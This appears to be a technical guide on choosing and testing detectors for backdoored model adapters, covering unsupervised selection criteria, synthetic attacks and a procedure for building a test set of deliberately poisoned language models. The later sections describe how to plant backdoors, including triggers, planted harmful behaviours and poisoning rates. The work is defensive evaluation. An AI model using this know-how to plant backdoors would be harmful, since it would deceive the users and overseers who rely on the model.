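A good detector has a low mass-volume curve, because it accepts the required share of benign cases and little else. It also has a high excess-mass curve, which measures the share of benign cases accepted minus t times the volume accepted. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) describes the mass-volume curve as a counterpart of the ROC curve for unlabelled data. Goix, Sabourin and Clémençon (2015) introduced the excess-mass curve in *On Anomaly Ranking and Excess-Mass Curves*.

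In the example with x and y, suppose both measurements must lie between −10 and 10, a total area of 400. To pass 99% of benign adapters, detectors A and B each accept an area of 103, and detector C accepts 29. The criterion therefore ranks C first and A and B equal, since it doesn't take into account whether backdoors affect x or y.

The ranking implicitly assumes that attacks are spread evenly over the whole space. Detector C would catch 93% of such attacks, and A and B would each catch 74%. Goix (2016) points out in *How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?* that using the mass-volume curve is equivalent to testing a detector on uniformly random outliers. The ranking can also depend on how the engineers express their features, because replacing a feature with its logarithm, for example, changes what "evenly" means.

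Goix tested both criteria on 12 datasets, using three detectors trained only on normal data, as the organisation's would be. The test was whether each criterion ranked a pair of detectors in the same order as AUROC did. Across all pairs on all datasets, excess mass gave the same order for 28 of 36, and mass-volume for 27. Goix concluded that "we (almost) do not need labels" to evaluate detectors.

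The detector with the best excess-mass score also had the best AUROC on nine datasets, but on the other three it had the worst. In one of those three, all the detectors had an AUROC above 0.99, so the choice hardly mattered. In another, where the anomalies were diseased trees in satellite images, excess mass ranked the detectors in the reverse of their AUROC order. The detector it ranked first had an AUROC of 0.325, compared with 0.698 for the best. Goix suspects that the diseased trees formed a cluster close to the normal data instead of being spread evenly.

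The organisation's candidates use different features, and volumes cannot be compared between spaces with different numbers of dimensions. Volumes are also hard to estimate in high-dimensional spaces. Goix avoids both problems by drawing five features at random, refitting the detector on them, calculating the criterion, and averaging the results over 50 draws. This evaluates the algorithm rather than the finished detector, and it misses any pattern that involves more than five features at once.

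### Isolated cases and agreeing detectors

A criterion called IREOS is based on the idea that an outlier is easy to separate from everything else. For each case, it trains a classifier to distinguish that case from all the others and records how easily the classifier succeeds. A detector does well on IREOS if the cases it gives high novelty scores are also easy to separate. The criterion assumes that attacks are isolated points, or small clumps whose size the user can specify. In a purely benign collection, the most isolated adapter may be the only one trained on a rare language, and giving it a high novelty score improves a detector's IREOS result.

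Cluster-quality measures use only the detector's scores. They divide the cases into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and rank a detector higher when its groups are compact and far apart. They assume that the data contain attacks and that a good detector gives attacks clearly higher scores. But a detector that assigned scores of 0 and 1 at random would also produce two perfectly compact groups.

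Consensus criteria compare the candidates with one another. The simplest, model centrality, measures how similarly each pair of candidates ranks the cases and selects the candidate with the highest average similarity to the rest. The reasoning is that good detectors resemble each other because they all come close to the truth, while bad detectors go wrong in different ways. Goswami, Challu and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection*, note that bad detectors can also produce similar results. If three of the organisation's five candidates measured x in slightly different ways, one of those three would probably be selected, even if every backdoor affected y.

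Goswami and colleagues also combine several criteria. Each criterion ranks the N candidates, a candidate in place r receives N − r points, and the candidate with the most points wins. They prove that adding criteria lowers the risk of putting two candidates in the wrong order, provided the criteria are independent and each is right more often than not. Nobody can check the second condition with benign data alone. They report that their combination worked as well as choosing with some labelled data, but their criteria included performance on synthetic anomalies.

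### Learning from earlier tasks

An experienced engineer might recommend a detector because it has worked on similar problems. *Automatic Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Zhao, Rossi and Akoglu, 2021) presents MetaOD, a system that automates this kind of judgement. Its method comes from services that recommend products to new customers.

MetaOD starts from a record of how well about 300 candidate detectors did on each of a collection of old datasets with known anomalies. It describes every dataset by a list of features. Some are ordinary statistics, such as variance and skewness, and others summarise the scores of four fast detectors. MetaOD then learns to predict the candidates' performance from these features. For a new dataset, it calculates the features and selects the candidate it predicts will do best. This takes less than a second and requires no labels for the new data.

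In the developers' tests, this was significantly better than always using one popular detector. The method assumes that the new task, including its anomalies, resembles some of the old ones. An archive of medical records and satellite images is unlikely to show which detector finds backdoors in adapters. An archive of earlier backdoor-detection tasks would be more relevant, but researchers would have made most of those backdoors themselves, so the method would again depend on synthetic attacks. *Automated Machine Learning for Unsupervised Tabular Tasks* (2025) also selects outlier detectors using past datasets, but is intended for cases where part of the data has labels.

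### A test of seven families of criteria

In *The Need for Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (2023), Ma, Zhao and colleagues compared these criteria on 39 datasets with known outliers. On each dataset, they trained 297 candidates by varying the settings of eight algorithms. They used each criterion to choose one candidate per dataset without the labels, then used the labels to evaluate the choice. The criteria belonged to seven families, of which three assess each candidate separately and four rely on consensus among candidates.

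The paper compares the results with those of a randomly chosen candidate and an isolation forest, a popular detector that repeatedly splits the data at random and gives high scores to cases that take few splits to isolate. The paper describes the isolation forest as having default settings, but its result is the average over 81 settings, so it represents an untuned isolation forest.

The table gives averages over the 39 datasets. Where a criterion had several versions, the table uses the best one. Average precision summarises how many of the flagged cases are outliers across all thresholds.

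| How the candidate was chosen | Average precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.342 | 0.704 |
| Cluster quality | 0.354 | 0.690 |
| Excess mass | 0.322 | 0.682 |
| Separability (IREOS) | 0.335 | 0.730 |
| Agreement between settings of one algorithm | 0.384 | 0.769 |
| Model centrality | 0.404 | 0.771 |
| Consensus weighted by trust (HITS) | 0.397 | 0.762 |
| Consensus of a selected group | 0.371 | 0.749 |
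| Always an isolation forest | 0.399 | 0.763 |

None of the criteria that assess candidates separately differed significantly from random choice in average precision. All the consensus criteria were significantly better than random choice, but none was significantly better than the isolation forest, even though using them requires training the whole pool of candidates. IREOS took more than 16 days on the largest dataset.

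The AUROC results are slightly more favourable. IREOS was significantly better than random choice, and model centrality was significantly better than the isolation forest, though by an average of only 0.008.

On 28 of the 39 datasets, at least one of the other seven algorithms had a higher average precision than an untuned isolation forest. The isolation forest was the best algorithm only on average over these datasets, so the comparison favours it. The criteria failed to identify the datasets on which another algorithm would have been better.

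### How far this applies to clean benign data

Ma and colleagues trained the detectors and calculated the criteria on the same unlabelled mixtures, in which 0.2% to 46% of cases were outliers. An organisation with only trusted adapters has a cleaner training set, but it contains few or no outliers and so provides less information for ranking the detectors.

This makes the poor results for cluster quality and IREOS more discouraging, because both look for outliers in the data and a clean benign set contains none. The consensus criteria succeeded on the mixtures, where candidates could agree about which cases were outliers, but that success may not carry over to a benign set. There, candidates can only agree about which benign adapters are unusual, and that may have nothing to do with backdoors. The organisation could instead measure agreement on newly submitted adapters, but if only ten in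 10,000 are malicious, those ten will barely affect the result.

Excess mass might do better on clean data. In Goix's experiment, it agreed with AUROC on 28 of 36 pairs when the training data were clean and on 26 when they contained anomalies, a small difference. Ma and colleagues also describe a version of the criterion that measures volume as a length on the score scale, while Goix measures it in feature space, so their result does not directly contradict Goix's.

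More recent work has not settled the matter. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* chooses its settings with another internal criterion, the contrast score margin from 2019. A study as large as Ma and colleagues' that used only clean benign data would be more relevant to the organisation than any of these.

### A default, or several detectors together

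Without attack examples, the safest course is to choose a sound default detector or an ensemble (several detectors combined into one), and to use benign data only to reject clearly broken candidates.

Combining detectors in an ensemble slightly lowers performance against each attack but avoids missing one kind entirely. In the example, the engineers could combine detectors A and B by flagging an adapter if either x or y is more than 2.807 from zero. The false positive rate is still 1%, and the ensemble catches 88% of the backdoored adapters in both scenarios, compared with 92% for the right detector and 1% for the wrong one. With five independent measurements instead of two, the limit rises to 3.09 and the detection rate falls to 82%. The benefit depends on the detectors measuring different things, because five versions of detector A would still miss a backdoor that affects only y.

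Different detectors produce scores on different scales, so Cui and colleagues rescale each detector's scores so that the lowest score on held-out normal images becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then average the rescaled scores across detectors. Their best ensemble had an average AUROC of 0.956 over six image collections, compared with 0.935 for the best single detector. The organisation can set a threshold on the combined score as it would for a single detector, provided that it rescales using benign adapters from outside the calibration set.

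Checks on benign data can expose several kinds of broken candidate:

- Its scores for the same adapters change greatly when the engineers retrain it with a different random seed. The random number generator from the start would fail this test.
- It gives almost every adapter the same score, so no useful threshold exists.
- It reconstructs benign adapters no better than if it always returned the average adapter.
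- It flags far more benign adapters than intended when they come from a new author or training script.

Passing these checks doesn't guarantee that a detector will recognize novel inputs. In Cui and colleagues' study, one autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.02 on images of colon tissue because it almost always gave diseased tissue a lower novelty score than healthy tissue. An ensemble that included it reached only 0.744 on those images, while the best single detector reached 0.981. Healthy images alone could not have revealed the problem, but even a few synthetic attacks resembling the disease might have.

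## Ranking candidate detectors with synthetic attacks

If the engineers make some synthetic attacks, they can compare candidate detectors by AUROC, but they have to assume that the detector that is best at finding synthetic attacks will also be best at finding real ones.

### How the method works

Fung and colleagues designed their version, SWSA (Selection With Synthetic Anomalies), for images. It has four steps:

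1. Split the benign examples at random into seeds and held-out normals.
2. Alter the seeds to make synthetic anomalies.
3. Mix the anomalies with the held-out normals and label each case.
4. Calculate every candidate's AUROC on the mixture and choose the candidate with the highest.

The experiments used two ways of altering the seeds. The first, CutPaste, copies a random patch of an image onto another part of the same image. The second blends two normal images with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. A general-purpose model works without further training. The method converts both images into the model's internal representation, mixes them in proportions of 30% and 70%, and generates an image with roughly the content of one and the style of the other. The results have realistic textures and backgrounds but contain things that no normal image would,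 such as a misshapen bird. With 20 seeds, pairing each of ten style images with each of ten content images gives 100 blends.

Engineers could do something similar with adapters by replacing one layer's weight change with the corresponding one from another trusted adapter, or by averaging two adapters.

Anyone who copies the method should keep the seeds and the held-out normals out of the detector's training data. In the paper's formulas, the nearest-neighbour detectors' bank contains the whole benign set. Held-out normals therefore score too low, and so do altered seeds, because each is close to its own original. Both effects distort the AUROC, possibly by different amounts for different candidates.

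### Results on 329 image tasks

Fung and colleagues tested SWSA on 200 bird species, 102 flower species, and 27 industrial products (15 from MVTec-AD and 12 from VisA). In each task, one species or product counted as normal. The ten candidates differed only in the pretrained network that turned images into features. Since the collections include real anomalies, the team could compare each selected candidate with the one that actually performed best.

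The table shows the average AUROC of the chosen candidate when the anomalies were all other species or all types of defect. The brackets show the number of tasks in which the method picked the best candidate.

| Tasks | Always the largest network | Chosen with blends | Chosen with CutPaste | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (200) | 0.982 (32) | 0.988 (109) | 0.966 (62) | 0.991 |
| Flowers (102) | 0.994 (49) | 0.994 (62) | 0.974 (37) | 0.997 |
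| MVTec-AD (15) | 0.733 (4) | 0.706 (2) | 0.717 (2) | 0.757 |
| VisA (12) | 0.765 (1) | 0.764 (0) | 0.772 (1) | 0.824 |

Random choice would find the best of ten candidates in about 20 of the 200 bird tasks, so finding it in 109 is a strong result. On MVTec-AD, random choice would find it in one or two of the 15 tasks, and each generator found it in two. The engineers would have done better there by ignoring the synthetic anomalies and taking the largest network.

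In a harder version of the tasks, the anomalies came only from the species or defect that was hardest to detect. Selection mattered more for birds in this version. The largest network had an AUROC of 0.653, choosing with blends raised it to 0.737, and the best possible choice had 0.826. On MVTec-AD, choosing with either generator again did worse than using the largest network.

The paper's summary claims are more favourable than these figures. It says in one place that SWSA selects the truly best model in seven of eight cases, in another that synthetic anomalies gave the best results in six of eight settings, and in the results caption that SWSA beat the simple alternatives in all eight. The figure of six is right for AUROC only if you count a tie and use whichever generator did better in each setting, but an engineer has to pick the generator in advance. Blends alone beat the largest network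 in four settings, tied in one and lost in three. CutPaste alone beat it in three and lost in five.

Fung and colleagues attribute the contrast to the kind of anomaly. In a plot of one network's features, images of a different species lay far from the normal images, and so did the blends. Industrial defects, such as a bent pin on a chip, lay among the normal images. CutPaste anomalies resembled these defects more closely than the blends did, but CutPaste still wasn't a good guide on MVTec-AD.

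The study also compared complete rankings of the ten candidates, using each candidate's AUROC averaged over all tasks in a collection. For both birds and flowers, blends put 42 of the 45 pairs of candidates in the same order as real anomalies from all other species did. The organisation faces a harder test because it has only one task, while averaging over 100 or 200 tasks removes much of the noise.

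### How hard a synthetic attack should be

Using unrelated data as anomalies would be easier than building a generator. Fung and colleagues tried this with Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs of many things. Almost every candidate had an AUROC of about 1, because nearly any detector can tell a random photograph from a picture of a circuit board. The resulting ranking had almost no correlation with the real one. On both industrial collections, the results were identical to those for the largest network, so the method probably chose that network each time. A file of random weights would be a similarly useless test for adapters.

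An attack can also be too weak to be useful. *How to spot outliers* (2026) describes a system for finding errors in financial data. Its developers had no confirmed real errors, so they tested it on injected ones. They did not inject scaling errors or sudden zeros into one set of profit-and-loss series, because those series are so volatile that such values also occur naturally. If no detector can distinguish the attacks from benign cases, every candidate has an AUROC of about 0.5, and any differences between them are due to chance.

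A simple model shows where the useful range lies. Suppose a candidate's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and an attack raises the average score by d. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Now suppose an attack of strength s raises the average score by 1.5s for candidate A and by s for candidate B, so A is always better.

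| Strength s | AUROC of A | AUROC of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With 100 attacks and 100 benign cases, the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the engineers could easily miss the gap at the lowest strength. At the highest strength, the exact gap is 0.002, or about 23 of the 10,000 pairs of an attack and a benign case. One odd benign adapter could account for all of those pairs. The comparison works best at intermediate strengths, where the candidates detect many of the attacks but still miss a fair number.

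A clear gap between candidates doesn't show that the attacks are realistic. Real attacks may be weaker or stronger than the synthetic ones, and the order of the candidates may change with strength, so the engineers should make each kind of attack at several strengths. *How to spot outliers* has a convenient way to set the strength. One of its injected errors grows steadily over at least ten days to a chosen multiple of the series' natural spread. For adapters, the engineers could measure the size of an alteration in standard deviations of the benign adapters.

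Keeping only the hardest synthetic attacks is unreliable. Fung and colleagues repeated their comparison of rankings with just the five anomalies that had the lowest novelty scores. For flowers, ranking with the blends then put 43 of 45 pairs in the right order, one more than before. But the number for CutPaste fell from 39 to 30, perhaps because in the hardest CutPaste images the patch landed on a similar background and changed almost nothing. Selecting attacks by a candidate detector's score also puts that detector at a disadvantage, so it is better to grade attacks by the size of the alteration.

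### A generator is an assumption about attacks

Let p(x) be the density of benign cases at x, and q(x) the density of synthetic attacks. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the detector with the highest detection rate against q at any given false positive rate flags a case when the ratio q(x)/p(x) is above a threshold. The best detector therefore depends on both p and q.

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, connect this ratio to a common trick, which is to train an ordinary classifier to separate benign data from artificial data. Suppose that a share s of the cases are benign and the rest are artificial. The probability that a case at x is benign is

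s p(x) / (s p(x) + (1 − s) q(x))

which is above one half exactly when p(x)/q(x) is above (1 − s)/s. The best possible classifier therefore flags a case when q(x)/p(x) is above s/(1 − s). With equal numbers of benign and artificial cases, it flags everything that is more probable under q than under p.

They conclude that the method is sound if one chooses the artificial data well, because that choice defines what counts as an anomaly. They point out that many popular density-based detectors make this choice implicitly by assuming that anomalies are spread uniformly.

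Their result also covers the excess-mass criterion, which assumes that attacks are spread evenly. They prove that a detector's excess mass equals 1 − (1 + t)e, where t is the weight on volume and e is the detector's classification error when benign cases make up 1/(1 + t) of the data. Ranking detectors by excess mass at a given t is therefore the same as ranking them by their error on this mix of benign and uniformly random cases.

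In the earlier example with measurements x and y, suppose the engineers' synthetic attacks all raise x by 4. The ratio q/p is then e^(4x − 8), which depends only on x and increases with it, so the best detector for these attacks flags high values of x. At a false positive rate of 1%, its threshold is 2.326 and it catches 95% of the synthetic attacks. Detector A, which flags both high and low values of x, catches 92%, so the engineers would choose the new detector. But if a real backdoor lowers x by 4, detector A still catches 92% and the new detector catches practically none.

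Engineers can reduce this risk by using several generators, but then they have to decide how many attacks to take from each. A candidate's AUROC on a mixture is the average of its AUROCs on each kind of attack, weighted by that kind's share of the mixture. Suppose one candidate reaches 0.95 on transplanted layers and 0.60 on blends, while another reaches 0.80 on both. The first wins only if transplants make up more than 57% of the attacks. If the engineers pool the attacks, the winner may therefore depend on shares they chose only for convenience.

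A lead on synthetic attacks can also disappear if some real attacks are unlike the synthetic ones. Suppose the synthetic attacks perfectly match 95% of real attacks, and a candidate leads its rival by 0.05 on them. If the rival detects all of the remaining 5% and the candidate scores them lower than any benign case, the candidate no longer leads on real attacks overall.

Fung and colleagues looked for a guarantee that would exclude such reversals. An earlier theorem limits how much the difference between two classifiers' error rates can change when synthetic data replace real data, and the limit depends on how much the two datasets differ. In the four tasks they checked, the limit was above 0.5, which is too large to guarantee anything about the ranking. The support for using synthetic attacks is therefore experimental.

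### Artificial faults in car sounds

The car-sound study by Kunte and colleagues, in which choosing by reconstruction error failed badly, was mainly a test of synthetic faults. The team altered spectrograms, which show how loud a sound is at each frequency and motor speed. Drawing on their knowledge of car acoustics, they used three alterations, each of which made part of the spectrogram between 12 and 30 decibels louder:

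- a narrow range of motor speeds, at all frequencies;
- a narrow range of frequencies, at all motor speeds;
- a narrow band whose frequency rises in proportion to motor speed, like the hum of a rotating part.

They mixed 100 altered sounds with 100 healthy ones and chose the autoencoder with the highest AUROC on this mix. It was also the best of the 28 over all faults, with an AUROC of 0.88. When they trained the autoencoders on 200 or 800 healthy sounds instead of 400, they no longer chose the best one this way, but their choice's AUROC was only 0.01 lower.

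The chosen network's performance varied widely between faults, which the overall figure does not show. Its AUROC was 1.00 for wind noise and for electrical noise from the inverter, 0.97 for gear whine and 0.89 for imbalance, but only 0.60 for modulation, a fluctuation caused by tones of nearly equal frequency. No candidate did well on modulation, so no method of choosing among them could have found a good detector for it.

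The study also shows the danger of validating with one kind of fault. Kunte and colleagues used each test fault in turn to choose a network for detecting the other four. With 200 training sounds, the network chosen using imbalance had an AUROC of 0.75 for wind noise, compared with 0.85 for the average candidate. The network chosen using the three alterations together reached 1.00.

This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the test faults were also artificial. The team synthesised them from recordings of a real car, and a jury of sound experts judged them realistic. Some resemble the alterations. The inverter fault, for instance, includes a constant 5,000 hertz tone, which is close to the second alteration. The study shows that one set of artificial faults can predict performance on another set designed by the same people.

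### Injected anomalies in time series

Goswami and colleagues used recordings that contain natural anomalies and some artificial ones. They injected nine kinds of anomaly into copies of each series, for example by adding noise, changing the speed, multiplying a stretch by a constant, or replacing it with a nearly flat line. They used each kind separately to choose among 19 detectors on ten datasets, and compared the resulting choices with random choices. The table gives the number of datasets on which the difference was statistically significant.

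| Basis for the choice | Better than random | Worse than random |
|---|---|---|
| Flat stretches | 8 | 0 |
| Rescaled stretches | 8 | 0 |
| Changed speed | 6 | 0 |
| Added noise | 5 | 0 |
| Single spikes | 3 | 1 |
| Prediction error (mean squared) | 3 | 4 |
| Model centrality (five neighbours) | 3 | 3 |

Most kinds of injection were clearly better than the criteria that use no synthetic anomalies. Spikes, which are probably the easiest of these anomalies to see, did worst. No kind of injection was best on every dataset, and each was significantly worse than the best possible choice on at least six. Flat stretches and changes of speed worked well for breathing data, where slowing and stopping are common signs of sleep apnoea. Goswami and colleagues suggest that domain experts could use knowledge like this to choose what to inject.

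An organisation that knows nothing about its future attacks could not fully reproduce this. Goswami and colleagues used the real labels to help identify the five kinds they recommend out of the nine. They argue that the same five should suit new datasets, since the selection did not seem to depend on the dataset.

More recent results are mixed. *TSB-AutoAD* (Liu, Lee and Paparrizos, 2025) tested 70 variants of 20 automated methods for time series. More than half of the variants were not significantly better than random choice, and three quarters did worse than always using the single detector with the best overall record. The benchmark covers many approaches besides synthetic injection, so these totals do not measure injection alone, but they show that a good default is hard to beat.

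In Berghaus (2026), *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, a language model edited a short program about 100 times per search and kept the version that best detected anomalies injected into training data. The search used no real anomaly labels. Berghaus calls the anomaly generator "an explicit prior over what an anomaly can look like". Many of the injected anomalies had values within the normal range, so that a program could not succeed just by flagging extreme values.

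The best search used Claude Opus 4.8, and its detectors ranked first more often than any rival on a benchmark with real labels. On series with one variable, its detector scored 53.9 on a measure of precision and recall, while the most similar published methods scored at most 35.0. Three other searches used the same injected anomalies, but their winning programs did far worse on those series. So a program can win a search on synthetic anomalies and still detect real ones poorly.

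### A procedure for the organisation

The following procedure uses synthetic attacks to look for a reason to depart from a sound default.

1. Name the default before making any attacks. It could be a well-tested detector or an ensemble.
2. Build at least three generators that alter benign adapters in unlike ways. One could transplant a layer from another adapter, one could average two adapters, and one could add a simple weight change in a random direction. Training poisoned models is more realistic but costs more.
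3. Make each attack at several strengths, including zero. A zero-strength attack passes through the same software but leaves the adapter unchanged. If a candidate's AUROC on these is clearly above 0.5, it may be detecting a trace of the processing, such as rounding when the file is saved.
4. Keep training adapters, seeds and held-out normals separate, and split them by author.
5. Calculate each candidate's AUROC separately for every generator and strength. Set aside the strengths at which all candidates are close to 0.5 or to 1.
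6. Compare the rankings. Choose a candidate over the default only if it is at or near the top for every generator.

Suppose the engineers obtain these AUROCs at a medium strength:

| Candidate | Transplanted layer | Averaged adapters | Added change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

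Candidate 1 is first for two generators and within 0.01 of first for the other, so the engineers can choose it if the other strengths give a similar result. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Five candidates form ten pairs, and two of these are in opposite order in the first two columns, so tau is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. Two random rankings of five candidates have a tau of at least 0.6 about 12% of the time, so tau alone is weak evidence with so few candidates, and it matters more that the same candidate stays near the top.

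Comparing the generators is safer than adding up their ranks. When Goswami and colleagues added up the ranks from their five preferred kinds of injection, the combined ranking beat random choice on only three or four of the ten datasets, although flat stretches alone had done so on eight. Using only the ranking that least disturbed the consensus worked better, beating random choice on seven. That method relies on most of the rankings being good, which the organisation cannot check without real attacks.

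Even if all the generators rank the detectors the same way, the top detector may still miss a kind of attack that no generator produces. *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert* (2026) tests a detector on nine kinds of artificial anomaly and acknowledges that success on them "does not establish coverage of all real failure modes". The organisation should therefore record which generators and strengths it used alongside the detector it chose.

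If the generators disagree about which candidate is best, the engineers should install the default unless they have independent grounds for expecting one kind of attack. Suppose candidate 5 came first on added changes and last on the other two kinds. The best detector would then depend on which kind the organisation will face, and averaging the three results would assume that all three kinds are equally common.

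## Building a test set of poisoned models from benign ones

An adapter with a transplanted layer is unusual but has no hidden behaviour. To test whether a detector recognises backdoors, the engineers need models with working ones. They can make some by fine-tuning benign models on data they have poisoned themselves. They then know each trigger and can check how the model responds to it.

They can build the set in six steps:

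1. Choose benign starting models.
2. Decide how to vary the planted behaviour, the trigger, the insertion method and the share of poisoned data.
3. Train each poisoned model beside a matched clean control, using the same script, ordinary data, settings and random seed.
4. Verify that the backdoor works and that the model otherwise behaves normally.
5. Label every model with its history and its measured behaviour.
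6. Split the set by attack family.

### Starting models and variation

The engineers can more easily train new benign adapters, using ordinary public datasets and the base models that staff use, than start from downloaded ones. They usually lack a downloaded adapter's training data, so they cannot train a matching version.

Whether the test models are trained from scratch or fine-tuned from a single source affects how hard the test is. TrojAI trained its models from scratch when resources allowed, so their weights were very different. According to Reese and colleagues, backdoors were significantly easier to detect in models fine-tuned from a single source, because a detector could look for anomalies in how each model's weights differed from the source. An adapter is exactly that difference, so good results on adapters may not carry over to whole models of unknown origin.

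Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, released about 800 backdoored language models, which show how widely a collection can vary:

| What varies | Range in ToxScreen |
|---|---|
| Base model | Six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters |
| Planted behaviour | Complying with harmful requests; labelling harmful prompts "safe"; answering in a very negative tone; being negative about one named person |
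| Trigger | A single word; a phrase; a group of related names; a style of writing; any mention of a particular person |
| Insertion method | Fine-tuning of all weights, or a LoRA adapter |
| Share of poisoned data | 1%, 5% or 10%, but 10% for most models |

Many test sets for backdoor defences are narrow. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images. Most evaluations used simple, visible patches as triggers. When they retested some of the defences on harder datasets and stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse.

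Varying how the models are poisoned also reduces the risk that a flaw in one method makes them all easy to detect. In an early TrojAI round with language models, the triggers were fixed phrases such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". Training had repeated the phrase so often that a poisoned model would complete it after seeing only "mercury", which made the backdoor very easy to detect. The test team later planted behaviours that change the meaning of an answer. For example, one model answered the question correctly and then advertised a fictional product.

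Another TrojAI experiment tried to recognise triggered inputs from a language model's internal activity, and its results depended on the position of the planted response. The average AUROC was 0.998 when training had always placed the response straight after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. The share of poisoned data and the learning rate made almost no difference. But *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) finds that training intensity, which covers these two settings and the number of passes through the data, strongly affects how hard it is to detect a backdoored model. It recommends testing on backdoors trained both more gently and more aggressively than usual. The engineers don't know in advance which factors matter for their detectors, so they should vary all of them.

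Four behaviours, five triggers, two insertion methods and three shares of poisoned data make 120 combinations, which is too many to train dozens of models for each. A practical compromise is to define families of models by one or two factors, such as trigger type and insertion method, and choose the other factors at random within each family.

The planted behaviours should also be mild, such as TrojAI's fictional advertisement, so that a leaked test model does little harm. If the engineers need some models with harmful behaviours to make the test realistic, they should store those models separately and never upload them to a shared repository.

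### Matched clean controls

Suppose the engineers train 50 poisoned adapters with their own script and compare them with 50 benign adapters downloaded from the repository. Besides the backdoor, the two groups differ in training data, software, learning rate and length of training. A detector could reach an AUROC of 1 by recognising the engineers' script, and it would then miss backdoors made with a different script.

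A matched clean control removes most of these differences. ToxScreen has one for every configuration. Its poisoned models train on three kinds of data: poisoned examples, requests of the same kind that lack the trigger and get normal answers, and ordinary instructions that preserve the model's general ability. The control trains on everything except the poisoned examples.

The random seed should match too. It affected one of Lelle's measurements more than poisoning did, so a detector could appear to find backdoors only because the poisoned and benign models had different seeds.

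Matching also lets the engineers make a more sensitive comparison by subtracting each control's novelty score from the score of its poisoned twin. This cancels the influence of the dataset, seed and settings they share. If the poisoned twin scores higher in 48 of 50 pairs, poisoning clearly affects the score. The detector may still be useless in practice, because one threshold has to work for adapters with different datasets and settings. The engineers therefore need both the paired comparison and the results at a single threshold.

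Training the control model without the poisoned examples creates a small mismatch. If they make up 10% of the training data, the control sees 10% fewer examples and, for the same number of passes, takes 10% fewer training steps. It has also never seen the trigger phrase. A detector could respond to either difference without detecting a backdoor.

### Sham models

The engineers can close this gap with a sham model, which is trained on harmless inserted examples. Each poisoned example has a harmless counterpart with the same trigger phrase in the same place, but with the correct answer. The rest of the training is identical. The sham model therefore sees the phrase as often as the poisoned model and trains for as long, but it isn't trained to behave differently when the phrase appears.

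*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses the same idea to test methods that compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. A model that sees the trigger in harmless examples also learns to recognise it, so this comparison alone cannot show whether a method has found the backdoor or the fine-tuning. The paper credits TrojAI with a precedent, since some of TrojAI's clean models had the trigger in their training data with the labels unchanged.

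Suppose three detectors each flag 1% of downloaded benign adapters and 90% of poisoned ones, but differ on the two kinds of control:

| Detector | Poisoned | Sham | Matched clean | What it probably responds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 2% | 1% | The backdoor |
| Q | 90% | 85% | 1% | The inserted phrase or the extra examples |
| R | 90% | 88% | 87% | The engineers' way of training |

Without controls, the three detectors would look equally good. Detector R is worthless for finding backdoors. Detector Q is harder to judge, because an unexplained phrase in the training data may justify a closer look at an adapter. But it would probably miss triggers other than fixed phrases, such as a writing style. It might also flag harmless adapters whose training examples all begin with the same template or legal notice.

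A flag on a sham model is a false positive, because the model is safe to use. The engineers should report the false positive rate for sham models separately, since adding a large group of them to the ordinary benign test set would make the overall rate depend on how many they chose to train.

Bulut's models with a hidden but harmless rule are another kind of sham. They contain a real trigger that changes their behaviour. If a detector flags them, it is responding to hidden behaviour in general, and the organisation has to decide whether it wants harmless cases flagged.

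### Verifying the backdoor

The basic measurement is the attack success rate. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, for example, a small language model answers questions about capital cities, and the user sometimes suggests a wrong answer. The model normally ignores the suggestion, but the backdoor makes it agree whenever the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model accepts the wrong suggestion, and is close to 1 for a working backdoor. Accuracy without the trigger should stay at its pre-poisoning level of about 0.88 for these models.

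The attack success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. ToxScreen's strongest backdoor for harmful requests in a 12-billion-parameter model succeeded on 79% of prompts with the trigger, but the model also complied with 45% of harmful requests without it, so the trigger accounts for only 34 percentage points. The engineers should also run triggered prompts through the matched clean control, in case the trigger phrase affects unpoisoned models too.

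Tests of a poisoned model should also include inserted strings other than the trigger. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random strings in place of the trigger. For a 4-billion-parameter model trained to label harmful prompts "safe", 97% of these strings had the same effect as the trigger. A test with only triggered and untriggered prompts would have missed this. The best backdoor of this type at that size had a success rate of 100% on triggered prompts and 1% on untriggered ones, which looks like a precise response to one word.

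A trigger can also be broader than its maker intended. One ToxScreen model learned to respond to phrases that refer to Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, with success rates of up to 97%. The label should describe the trigger the model actually learned.

The prompts used for verification must be new to the model, because it may have memorised its poisoned examples. For harmful requests, Hughes and colleagues used 100 prompts from each of three collections that they had not used for training or model selection. They report that success rates remained high on unseen prompts.

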